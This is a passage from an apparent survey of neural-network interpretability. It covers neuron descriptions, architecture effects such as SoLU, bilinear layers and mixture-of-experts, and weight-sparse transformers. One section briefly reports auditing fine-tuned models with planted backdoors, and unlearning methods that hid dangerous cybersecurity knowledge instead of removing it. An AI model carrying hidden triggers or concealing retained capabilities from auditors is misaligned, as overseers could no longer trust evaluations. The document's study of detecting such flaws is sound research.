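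### Testing the descriptions

An audit relies on someone's judgement that a neuron has a single function. Tigges and colleagues went further by having AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them. The descriptions were then used to make predictions.

Tigges and colleagues first changed what it means for a neuron to have one function. Earlier raters had mostly looked at whether the texts that activate a neuron resemble each other. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it in each text and how later neurons use its output, then grouped the cases that work the same way into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

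In the detection test, a second model received a neuron's description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text is an easy comparison, because a passage about the Titanic is much easier to tell from a recipe than from a passage about another shipwreck.

Detection also gets harder when the target is rare. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 100 out of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both on those passages and on the rest. It will correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its flags will be right.

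The simulation test is more demanding. A model read the description and estimated the neuron's activation token by token in passages where the neuron is highly active. The researchers replaced the real activations with these estimates and measured how much of the increase in loss from removing the neuron was reversed. On average, the estimates achieved 73% of the best possible reduction. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and the best possible reduction in this test was 0.08, the estimates would lower the loss by about 0.058.

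For the third test, a model used the description to write new text meant to activate the neuron. Some of this text activated it more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that only listed what the top passages had in common would be unlikely to produce such text, so the result suggests that Tigges and colleagues identified something the neuron responds to. It doesn't rule out that the neuron also responds to things the description misses, much as the dictionary entry for words starting with S was inactive on "short".

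### What a neuron adds

All three tests are about when a neuron fires. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, studied what a neuron contributes once it fires, which can make a confusing neuron much easier to understand.

One neuron in layer 28 of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B promotes the token "John" in response to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its activation is negative in both cases, so the model subtracts the neuron's output vector, and the reverse of that vector corresponds to "John". The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, and an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention the name John.

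Every neuron has one fixed output vector, but that vector could mix unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. If every layer used its own code, a description of a neuron in layer 5 would help little in working out what layer 20 does with its output.

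They interpreted the output vectors with the J-lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that noise from some positions in the text corrupts the average the J-lens relies on, and built an improved version. A better lens could raise or lower the 1% figure, but the figure would have to be badly wrong to support the view that neurons are arbitrary bundles.

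A researcher who knows that the neuron promotes "John" knows its effect on the output, but not everything that activates it. The neuron responds to both a hacking tool and a Gospel, and the researcher has to study its inputs to learn whether it will also fire for John Lennon.

### More neurons on every token

The most substantial reply to the Goodfire work concerns how many neurons a person would have to read. inneratom-ai took the 2.9% rise in loss as a fixed limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within it. The models ranged from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning every neuron in an MLP layer runs on every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models.

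In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, which sounds like good news for anyone hoping to read them. But the largest Gemma has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs went up:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
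| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

At one description per second, reading about 286,000 neurons would take more than three days without a break, and that covers a single token.

These counts give less reason to hope that sparsity will keep explanations short as models grow, but they don't show that any individual neuron is hard to read. A larger model also makes better predictions, and some of its extra neurons presumably handle details that the smaller model gets wrong. Circuits for one narrow contrast, such as "like" against "likes", can be much smaller because they leave out everything the two answers have in common.

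inneratom-ai also recalculated the headline figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Goodfire had tested. Tigges and colleagues had left its shared expert, which runs on every token, untouched and out of the count. Including it, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough to stay within the budget. These are still small shares, but they are noticeably larger than the published one.

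inneratom-ai called a neuron selective if its strongest activations fall on only a few different tokens. Expert neurons score well on this measure, but they run only on the tokens that the router sends them. If an expert received only "the", "a" and "an", every neuron in it would look selective, because its strongest activations could fall on no more than three different tokens.

To check for this, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective as they had with the router's groups, so the sorting accounted for much of their apparent selectivity. inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

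This matters most for the results of Tigges and colleagues, whose main measurements come from expert neurons. It can't explain the evidence from dense models, which have no router. That evidence includes Cammarata's 90% estimate and the experiments by Arora and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study that will test the 90% claim directly.

### Unfamiliar text

Any description of a neuron starts from a collection of texts, and *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the choice of texts may determine the result. Researchers originally studied models' internals partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in untested situations, so an explanation that works only on ordinary text would miss the cases that matter most.

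The post lists kinds of text that would make a better test, including gibberish, jailbreaks, strange strings that make models behave erratically, system prompts, and puzzles with a new pattern that the model has to pick up from the prompt. Attribution graphs already have trouble with such text, as the scrambled malware request to Claude 3.5 Haiku showed. Neurons have no error terms, but their descriptions could stop fitting on such text.

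testingthewaters also proposes comparing an explanation with simply reading the prompt. If the prompt mentions the Titanic, it isn't very informative to learn that a Titanic neuron is active. The password-cracking example does somewhat better, because few people would guess from the prompt that the model produces "John the Ripper" with a neuron it also uses for the Gospel.

Tigges and colleagues partly answer this objection, because they generated text beyond the corpus and the neurons responded to it as predicted. But an agent that writes text to match a description is looking for cases where the description works, and a safety researcher also needs to find the cases where it fails.

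An older worry is that even good descriptions may mean nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance, and regions of the salmon's brain seemed to predict emotions. When an articulate language model describes hundreds of thousands of neurons, some of its descriptions will also fit by chance.

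Detection scores are the most vulnerable to this problem. Heap and colleagues found that dictionary entries from untrained transformers can get good descriptions, and an untrained neuron that happened to respond to one word might too. The simulation test is safer because removing a neuron from an untrained model should do little damage, so even a good description could repair very little.

### From descriptions to decisions

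Several well-known researchers thought the essay had not changed the overall state of the field, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

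The claim about individual neurons is no longer just "a hunch", since Tigges and colleagues published their tests a few weeks later. The phrase better describes the hope that readable neurons will lead to an understanding of whole networks. Africa (2026) calls the most optimistic version of that hope highly speculative in *David Africa's Shortform*, a sympathetic summary of the essay.

Nobody can check Hilton's figure, because there is no agreed way to measure what share of a model researchers understand. But it could be roughly right even if Cammarata's 90% is also right. In the modular-addition network, simple formulas could stand in for most of the neurons, yet Nanda and colleagues still hadn't worked out how the layer multiplies, and a description like "the Titanic, and sometimes other voyages" is much looser than a formula.

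Cammarata concedes that he hasn't offered a full solution and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. They could matter a lot for predicting decisions. Suppose two candidate tokens have logits that differ by 1, and 200 neurons contribute to the difference. If descriptions let us estimate each contribution to within about 0.1, and the errors are independent, the total error is about 0.1 × √200, or 1.4. We could describe every neuron well and still not know which token the model will choose. Tigges and colleagues simulated neurons from their descriptions, but undoing part of the damage from removing a neuron is much easier than predicting the model's answer.

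Practical uses don't always need that much precision. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons as ready-made safety tools, choosing them by what makes them fire and what they add to the output. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally beat keyword and similarity search but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. These results are more impressive because the neurons needed no labelled data or extra training.

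They also compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals. Some of the fine-tuned models had deliberately planted flaws, such as a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour), and the neurons helped an auditor find the flaws. Developers had tried to make other models forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested seemed to hide this knowledge without removing it, and the neurons helped show how. An auditor who only questioned the models could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

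## How do ordinary architecture choices change what can be explained?

Engineers choose an architecture to make a network more accurate, cheaper to run or easier to train, but the choice can also make it easier or harder to explain. A new design gives researchers different parts to study, and it can change what the network learns. For example, in networks trained on modular addition, replacing learned attention with constant attention seemed to change the algorithm they learned from one called "Clock" to one called "Pizza".

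### Connections that depend on the text

A stand-alone feed-forward network uses the same connection weights for every input. In the exclusive-or network that counts its inputs, for example, h₂ always lowers the output by twice its activation, and anyone can read that from the weights. In a transformer, the connection between two positions depends on the text. How strongly "all" affects the vector at "the" depends on an attention weight, which the head recalculates for each text.

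Attention weights at least show where each head took its information from. An MLP layer has no equivalent, and in the original transformer it has twice as many weights as the attention layer before it. Its activations show which neurons were active, but a researcher still has to find out what those neurons do.

Attention is hard to analyse without running the model, partly because of the softmax. Leaving out the output matrix, a head computes

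output at i = Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)

where sᵢⱼ is the score that position i gives position j. The denominator makes each word's contribution depend on all the others. If exp(s) is 2 for "Thanks" and the other words add up to 8, "Thanks" gets a weight of 0.2. If the others add up to 18, it gets 0.1, although its own score hasn't changed.

*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) avoids this problem for some heads in GPT-2 small. When a head spreads its attention widely and depends little on what the words are, its softmax denominator stays close to an average for that kind of text. The method measures typical denominators on a sample text and treats them as constants, so that each word contributes separately. Adding up several such heads gives a simple summary of the surrounding text, which approximates what later neurons receive from those heads. The paper used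 this summary to find a first-layer neuron that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The method wouldn't work for an induction head, which attends sharply to one position because of what the words are.

### Adding to a shared stream

If each layer passed its output only to the next one, a network with 24 layers would have 23 direct connections between layers. With a residual stream, any layer can read what any earlier layer wrote, so there are 276 direct connections. To explain what a layer responds to, a researcher may therefore have to consider everything before it. But the residual stream also lets researchers measure each layer's contribution separately.

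Those measurements are most useful if later layers don't erase what earlier ones added. Grimalt (2026), in *What Extra Euler Steps Reveal About Residual Networks*, examined this in image classifiers, including ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Each residual block turns x into x + f(x). Grimalt replaced that step with R smaller ones, recalculating f(x) before each and adding f(x)/R. Even with 128 smaller steps per block, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Blending the weights of neighbouring blocks lowered accuracy by 8 to 23 points, so neighbouring blocks don't seem to be versions of the same step.

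In one ConvNeXt, nine consecutive blocks wrote in nearly perpendicular directions, and no later block undid what an earlier one had written. This makes the network easier to explain block by block. Language models may be harder to explain this way, since Ahmad and colleagues found many later parts that counteract earlier ones.

### An image classifier with readable neurons

The Circuits researchers studied InceptionV1, a 2014 network, more closely than any other, and found almost no readable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata's October 2026 essay reports that after ordinary architectural improvements, with no change to the model's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Versions that differed in size by a factor of 300 were also broadly readable, though neurons in the smaller ones covered wider categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

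According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese news article, the newer network is a ConvNeXt, and its improvements include residual connections. ConvNeXt also differs from InceptionV1 in its convolutions, activation function and normalisation, and it lacks the parallel branches found in many of InceptionV1's layers. Comparing two such different designs can't show which change made the neurons readable. Cammarata says the old design made the later layers "overflow", and that changes meant to help deep layers learn also made them clearer. Adding only residual connections to InceptionV1 would test part of this explanation.

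Feature visualisation starts from noise and adjusts it step by step into an image that strongly activates a neuron. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) describes how Cammarata's team also retuned this method to follow the activations that real images produce, and looked at what suppresses each neuron. The team found that the famous neuron for cat faces and car fronts responds to sharp V shapes, including foxes' faces and jets of water, and that round shapes suppress it.

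高 puts the original estimate for InceptionV1's last layer at about 5% and adds that the new tools made InceptionV1 itself much more readable, so some of the jump from 5% to 99% comes from the tools. Architecture probably explains some of it too, because Cammarata still got messy deep layers when he retrained the original design.

Cammarata's own team judged whether the neurons were clear. Outside raters who didn't know which network each neuron came from would provide stronger evidence, especially if they used the same tools for both networks. In 2023, other researchers ran an experiment closer to this with nine image networks. They showed volunteers images that strongly activated or suppressed part of a network, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. The experiment used older visualisation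 methods, but it asked people to make predictions, which is harder than deciding that a neuron looks clear.

To test what happens when a network has too few neurons, Cammarata's team also cut one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If lack of space caused superposition, each of the ten neurons should have responded to a mixture of unrelated things. According to 高, they stayed readable and became broader, and a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had each detected curves at a particular angle.

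*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same layer and found dictionary entries for curves at angles between those of the known curve neurons. This doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata. A curve at an in-between angle partly activates the two neurons on either side, and an autoencoder can give that combination its own entry. The new entries might be hidden features, or just finer divisions of a continuous range of angles.

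Another of Gorton's examples is harder to explain as a broad category. One neuron responded to curves in two very different orientations, and the autoencoder split it into two single-curve entries and a weaker double-curve entry. When Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, the double-curve entry shrank and the other two grew. But a stronger penalty can itself cause splits, so this doesn't prove that the network treats the two curves as separate features.

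### Activation functions

An activation function is one reason to expect individual neurons to mean anything. A researcher could rotate every vector in the residual stream, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get a model that computes the same thing, so no single entry of the stream is special. But ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons' values would change its results. Researchers showed in 2017 that rotating an image network's activations can destroy the meaning of its individual units without making the activations less useful for classifying images.

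In 2022, Anthropic researchers tried to encourage readable neurons with a new activation function, the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax runs over all the neurons in the layer, so strongly active neurons suppress the rest. Suppose a layer has eight neurons. If a feature gives one neuron an input of 4 and the others 0, the active neuron's output is about 3.5. If the feature gives four neurons an input of 2 each, the input vector has the same length, but each of the four outputs about 0.44. The vector's length falls from 4 to about 0.9, so the network does better when an important feature has its own neuron.

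The researchers compared ordinary and SoLU models at five sizes, the largest with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters. At each size, evaluators looked at 60 neurons from each kind of model without knowing which was which. They could quickly think of a clear explanation for 35% of the ordinary neurons and 60% of the SoLU ones. The evaluators were some of the researchers, and their explanations were untested guesses, each based on about 20 pieces of text. But the blinding makes this better evidence than most for an effect of architecture.

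SoLU on its own made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller. Adding a layer norm after SoLU fixed this but may have hidden some features. When no neuron is strongly active, the layer norm scales the small activations back up, so features spread over many neurons can still have an effect. Anyone who studied only the strong activations would miss these features and might think they had found them all.

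Engineers adopted SwiGLU because it improved performance, but it lets a neuron reach the same activation in two ways. It reads two values from the residual stream, applies the SiLU function to one of them (the gate value), and multiplies the result by the other. A gate value of 2 and a second value of 1.5 give about 2.64, and so do a gate value of −1.28 and a second value of −9.5. Activations produced with a negative gate value are usually weak, because SiLU never goes below about −0.28. Researchers can therefore sometimes ignore either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron. For example, Shone and Dunlap found that in the neuron that promotes "John", only the negative activations occurred with the gate open.

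Removing SiLU from this design leaves a bilinear layer, whose neurons simply multiply two readings:

aᵢ = (gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x)

This makes it possible to analyse the layer without running any text through it. To find how the layer affects one output, such as the logit for "fish", let cᵢ be the effect of one unit of neuron i's activation on that output. The total effect is

Σᵢ cᵢ(gᵢ · x)(uᵢ · x) = xᵀBx

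where B is a table of numbers that depends only on the weights. Standard linear algebra then rewrites this as a weighted sum of squares:

xᵀBx = λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

The directions e₁, e₂ and so on show which patterns in the input raise or lower the output, and the numbers λ₁, λ₂ and so on show by how much. For a layer that multiplies two inputs, for example, this gives

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

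which is the same identity that makes a network of ReLUs multiply, except that here it comes straight from the weights. A ReLU layer has no single table like B, because different neurons are on for different inputs.

A single bilinear neuron can also compute exclusive-or. If both its weight vectors are (1, −1), its activation is (x₁ − x₂)², which equals the exclusive-or for all four pairs of binary inputs.

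Michael Pearce and colleagues used this method in 2024 on image classifiers and small language models. They found readable patterns in the weights and used them to construct images that fooled a classifier. They also identified some small language-model circuits from the weights alone. Bilinear layers perform competitively with ordinary ones, but stacking them makes the analysis harder. Each layer can double the highest power of the input, so twelve layers can produce terms with the input raised to the power 4,096, even before counting attention.

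### Removing layer norm

Layer norm complicates the residual stream's most useful property, which is that contributions to it add up. Suppose a simplified layer norm divides each vector by its length, and a logit equals the first entry of the result. If the stream is (5, 0), the logit is 1. If another layer adds (0, 12), the length becomes 13 and the logit falls to about 0.38, even though that layer added nothing to the first entry. Some neurons in GPT-2 seem to flatten the output probabilities this way without changing which token is most likely.

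A trained model can work without layer norm. In 2025, Luca Baroni and colleagues replaced the changing scale in each layer norm with a fixed number while training the GPT-2 models a little further. Multiplying by a fixed number is a linear step, so they could merge it into the neighbouring weights. Removing every layer norm from the largest GPT-2 model raised its loss by only about 0.03.

In the models without layer norm, each part's direct contributions add up exactly to the logits, and the neurons that adjusted confidence no longer have an effect. But attribution patching, a fast way to estimate the results of activation patching, didn't become noticeably more accurate, so layer norm can't be the main reason those estimates go wrong. The edited models also differ slightly from the originals, so an explanation of one still needs checking on the other.

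### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model has fewer active neurons on each token than a dense model of the same size. Cammarata found neurons about equally readable in both kinds of model and reported similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. The comparison is hard to judge because a router can make expert neurons look selective by controlling which tokens they receive.

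Routing also complicates activation patching because, as Barez and colleagues point out, changing an activation in one layer can change which experts later layers use. Suppose a router scores two experts at 2.1 and 2.0 and uses the one with the higher score. A patch that raises the second score by 0.2 brings in a different expert, with hundreds of different neurons. The output may change a lot, and it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the patched information and how much from the switch. A researcher can hold the routing fixed, much as attribution graphs hold attention fixed, but the result doesn't explain how the model selected its experts.

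The number of possible routes is another obstacle. Some models have 8 experts per layer and others have 256 or more. Choosing 2 experts out of 8 gives a router 28 possible combinations in each layer, while choosing 8 out of 256 gives it about 410 trillion. Even if the router used all 256 experts equally, each would process only one token in 32, so collecting the same number of examples for each neuron would take 32 times as much text as in a dense model.

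### Models with a running memory

Attention can look back at any earlier token directly. A recurrent network has to fit everything it remembers into a hidden state of fixed size, which it updates at each step. Modern versions include RWKV and state-space models such as Mamba. In a simplified form, a state-space layer computes

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ
yₜ = Cₜhₜ

where xₜ is the current input, hₜ is the state and yₜ is the output. In Mamba, these multipliers can depend on the input, which lets the model decide what to keep or forget.

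Following the equations backwards shows how much an earlier token j contributes to the output at t:

contribution of j = Cₜ Aₜ Aₜ₋₁ … Aⱼ₊₁ Bⱼ xⱼ

If every A is 0.9, for example, a token 20 steps back keeps about 12% of its strength in the state. If one A is 0, the state retains nothing from earlier tokens. Like attention weights, these contributions show where information came from but not why the model kept it.

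Patching is less precise in recurrent layers than in attention layers. After 1,000 tokens, an attention layer still has a separate key and value for each token, so a researcher can replace just the ones for "Mary". A recurrent layer has a single state, which mixes information about "Mary" with everything else it has stored. Small recurrent networks can also be hard to explain, as ARC's 432-parameter network was.

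Even so, in 2024 Danielle Ensign and Adrià Garriga-Alonso partly worked out how a Mamba model handles the task with Mary and John. They found a bottleneck at layer 39, where the model stored the names linearly in its state. It is encouraging that the same tests could locate a mechanism in such a different design, although this is only one well-studied task.

### Models that reuse their layers

A looped model applies the same block several times. This leaves fewer weights to explain, but the same neuron can do different things on different passes. Deleting a neuron removes it from every pass, so to find out what it does on the third pass, a researcher has to change its activation on that pass alone.

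Grimalt tried this kind of sharing in ConvNeXt by giving those nine blocks a single set of weights. This cut the model's parameters by 34% and its accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. Its internal state changed smoothly from one pass to the next, instead of turning sharply at each block. After three of the nine passes, the model's later layers could already classify 72.2% of images correctly, compared with 32.5% in the standard version.

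A tool like the logit lens might therefore work better on looped models. But reading an early answer doesn't explain how the model reached it, and the result comes from one image network, with two training runs for each version. Grimalt suggests testing looped language models next.

### Which methods carry over

Researchers developed most current interpretability methods on transformers that predict the next token. The methods that transfer most easily to other architectures require little more than reading or changing activations. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have adapted steering, model editing and the tuned lens (a trained version of the logit lens), among other methods, to recurrent, state-space or vision-language models, with varying success.

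Sparse autoencoders also need only a set of activations. Besides Gorton's work on InceptionV1, Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on the last stage of a ConvNeXt that classifies aircraft. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, studied about 6,600 features across the layers of vision transformers, then replaced the models' computations with these features in the residual stream and traced how simple visual patterns developed into more abstract concepts. The doubts about whether dictionary entries are the model's own features apply to these networks too.

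A network's design can still make it harder to explain. Gorton at first trained autoencoders on one branch of an InceptionV1 layer at a time, expecting each feature to stay within a branch. Later experiments showed that many features were spread across several branches.

Methods that rely on a transformer's particular parts don't carry over directly to other architectures. A convolutional network has no attention heads to trace, although its focus on small areas of an image might make its circuits more self-contained. Barez and colleagues say that large-scale studies of modern convolutional networks are still limited. Many experiments measure the logit of the next token, but diffusion language models fill in many tokens at once over several rounds, so there may be no single next token to measure.

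Researchers might get around these differences by converting a model into a design that is easier to study. In *Network of Theseus (like the ship)*, Cheung (2025) replaced trained networks part by part, turning a convolutional network into a multilayer perceptron and GPT-2 into a recurrent network, while keeping most of their abilities. But the converted model may produce the same outputs by a different mechanism from the original.

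| Choice | Effect on explanation | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Records where information moved, but not why | Strong |
| Residual stream | Contributions add up, but every layer can affect all later ones | Strong, as it follows from the design |
| ConvNeXt instead of InceptionV1 | More readable neurons in the last layer | Suggestive, since several parts of the design and the viewing tools changed |
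| SoLU | More readable neurons, though some features may be harder to find | Moderate for the gain, weaker for the hidden features |
| SwiGLU | Positive and negative activations need separate descriptions | Strong for the mathematics, weak for the overall effect |
| Bilinear layers | Researchers can analyse a layer from its weights | Strong for one layer, limited for whole models |
| Removing layer norm | Direct contributions become exact, but patching estimates hardly improve | Good for GPT-2 |
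| Mixture of experts | Fewer active neurons, but patches can change the routing | Strong for the routing problem, unsettled for readability |
| Recurrent and state-space layers | A single state mixes information from many tokens | Strong for the difference in design, early for what methods can recover |
| Looped layers | Fewer weights, but each can have several uses | Weak, mostly from one image network |

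## Can a network be built to be explainable, and at what cost?

Most interpretability research is about explaining networks that engineers built only to perform well. Some researchers instead design models to be understandable from the start, and accept that these models will be less accurate or need more computing power.

### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known argument for this approach in 2019. She wanted people who make high-stakes decisions, such as judges and doctors, to use interpretable models instead of relying on explanations of opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly could replace it, but one that matches it 90% of the time is wrong about one decision in ten, and the people affected can't tell whether the explanation of their own decision is wrong.

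Rudin also denied that interpretable models have to be less accurate. Some American courts estimate a defendant's risk of another arrest with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that can draw on more than a hundred facts about the person. Rudin pointed to a short list of rules that was about as accurate on data from Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can check whether the court applied these rules correctly, and critics can object to their use of age and sex.

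The argument is strongest for data in tables, where each column already means something. A generalised additive model, for example, gives every column its own curve and adds up the results:

risk = f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier model of this kind that predicted deaths from pneumonia. Its asthma term lowered the predicted risk, because patients with asthma had received more aggressive care. Anyone who looked at the model could spot the problem, because asthma had its own term.

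Text is different, because a single token means little without the tokens around it. No model that people can read like a list of rules has performed nearly as well as a large language model on general language tasks. Researchers have therefore tried to make neural networks themselves easier to read.

### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron in an ordinary, "dense" transformer reads from and writes to every entry of the residual stream. In a weight-sparse transformer, a neuron has only a few connections, too few to spread a concept over many entries.

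After each training update, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If half the weights are kept, a matrix containing 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −0.7 becomes 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. Zeroed weights still receive updates, so one can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough. The number of weights kept starts high and falls over the first half of training. Most of the models have eight layers and a residual stream with 2,048 entries.

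To measure whether this helped, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that was still good at it. The search gives every node an on-off switch, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads or writes one entry of the stream. It freezes the nodes that are off at their average activation and minimises

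task loss + penalty × number of nodes left on

The target was a task loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% on the right token. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss. Removing a circuit but keeping the rest of the network badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Deleting weights from an already trained network doesn't have the same effect. In vision transformers pruned this way, the circuits for each class had fewer weights but just as many nodes.

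### How a sparse transformer closes a quotation mark

A Python string can begin with a single or double quotation mark and must end with the same kind. The circuit for choosing the matching closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

At the opening quotation mark, one neuron in the first MLP layer is positive for either kind of mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. Its query at the end of the string is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies the second neuron's sign to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

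In an invented example, the opening quotation mark gets an attention score of 4 and five other tokens get 0. Softmax then gives the opening mark a weight of about 0.92. If the mark's value is 1 when it is double and −1 when it is single, the head adds about 0.92 or −0.92 to the residual stream. Attribution graphs don't show why attention goes to a particular token, but this circuit does.

A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, so in simplified form

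signal = open brackets / tokens so far

Two open brackets in 20 tokens give a value of 0.1 and one gives 0.05, so the model can distinguish a nested list from a flat one. But two open brackets in 80 tokens give only 0.025. If the explanation is right, the model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size.

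These three circuits are favourable cases, chosen because they looked simple, and the researchers spent about a day examining each by hand. Many nodes in circuits for harder tasks still served several functions. Even the bracket circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the description add another 1,217.

### When a small circuit misleads

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. But the search could also find circuits for things the model didn't do.

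One task was to continue "when leo ran to the beach" with "he", or with "she" after a female name. Drori then replaced "he" and "she" with the nonsensical answers "is" and "when". The search found a circuit that got more than 95% of these right with about 30 nodes, while the circuit for the real task had about 10.

Another task used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In the sentences used to search for circuits, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could match the pronoun to the first name or choose the opposite of the second. The complete model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must usually have matched the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those runs gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders were the same.

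Drori concludes that the problem lies in the search method rather than in sparse training. Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, so the OpenAI circuits may be more reliable. A commenter on the post suggested a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which of the discarded nodes to remove. Without such a test, the search can discard important nodes whose effects cancel each other out.

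Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places, such as "the current token is a number". They then restored the weight only where the rule held.

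If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it only where the rule holds cuts that increase to 0.0002, the rule accounts for 80% of the weight's effect. A rule passed if it accounted for at least 75% of the effect, if restoring the weight everywhere else undid no more than 25% of the increase, and if the rule held on at most half of the text.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably across ten new samples |
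|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from Drori | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

(The percentages cover only weights that aren't zero.)

A dense model spreads its computation over more weights, so each has a smaller effect and is harder to measure. That probably explains part of the gap between the dense and sparse models, although even for the few influential weights in the dense models, the rules held up worse on new text. In one sparse neuron that responds to numbers, different input weights mattered for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. But the rules describe only when a weight matters, without explaining what it computes, and at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model had no reliable rule.

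### The cost of sparsity, and a link to ordinary models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability, partly because of hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its general-purpose circuits, which scattered nonzero weights usually require. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones and probably won't match the most capable models.

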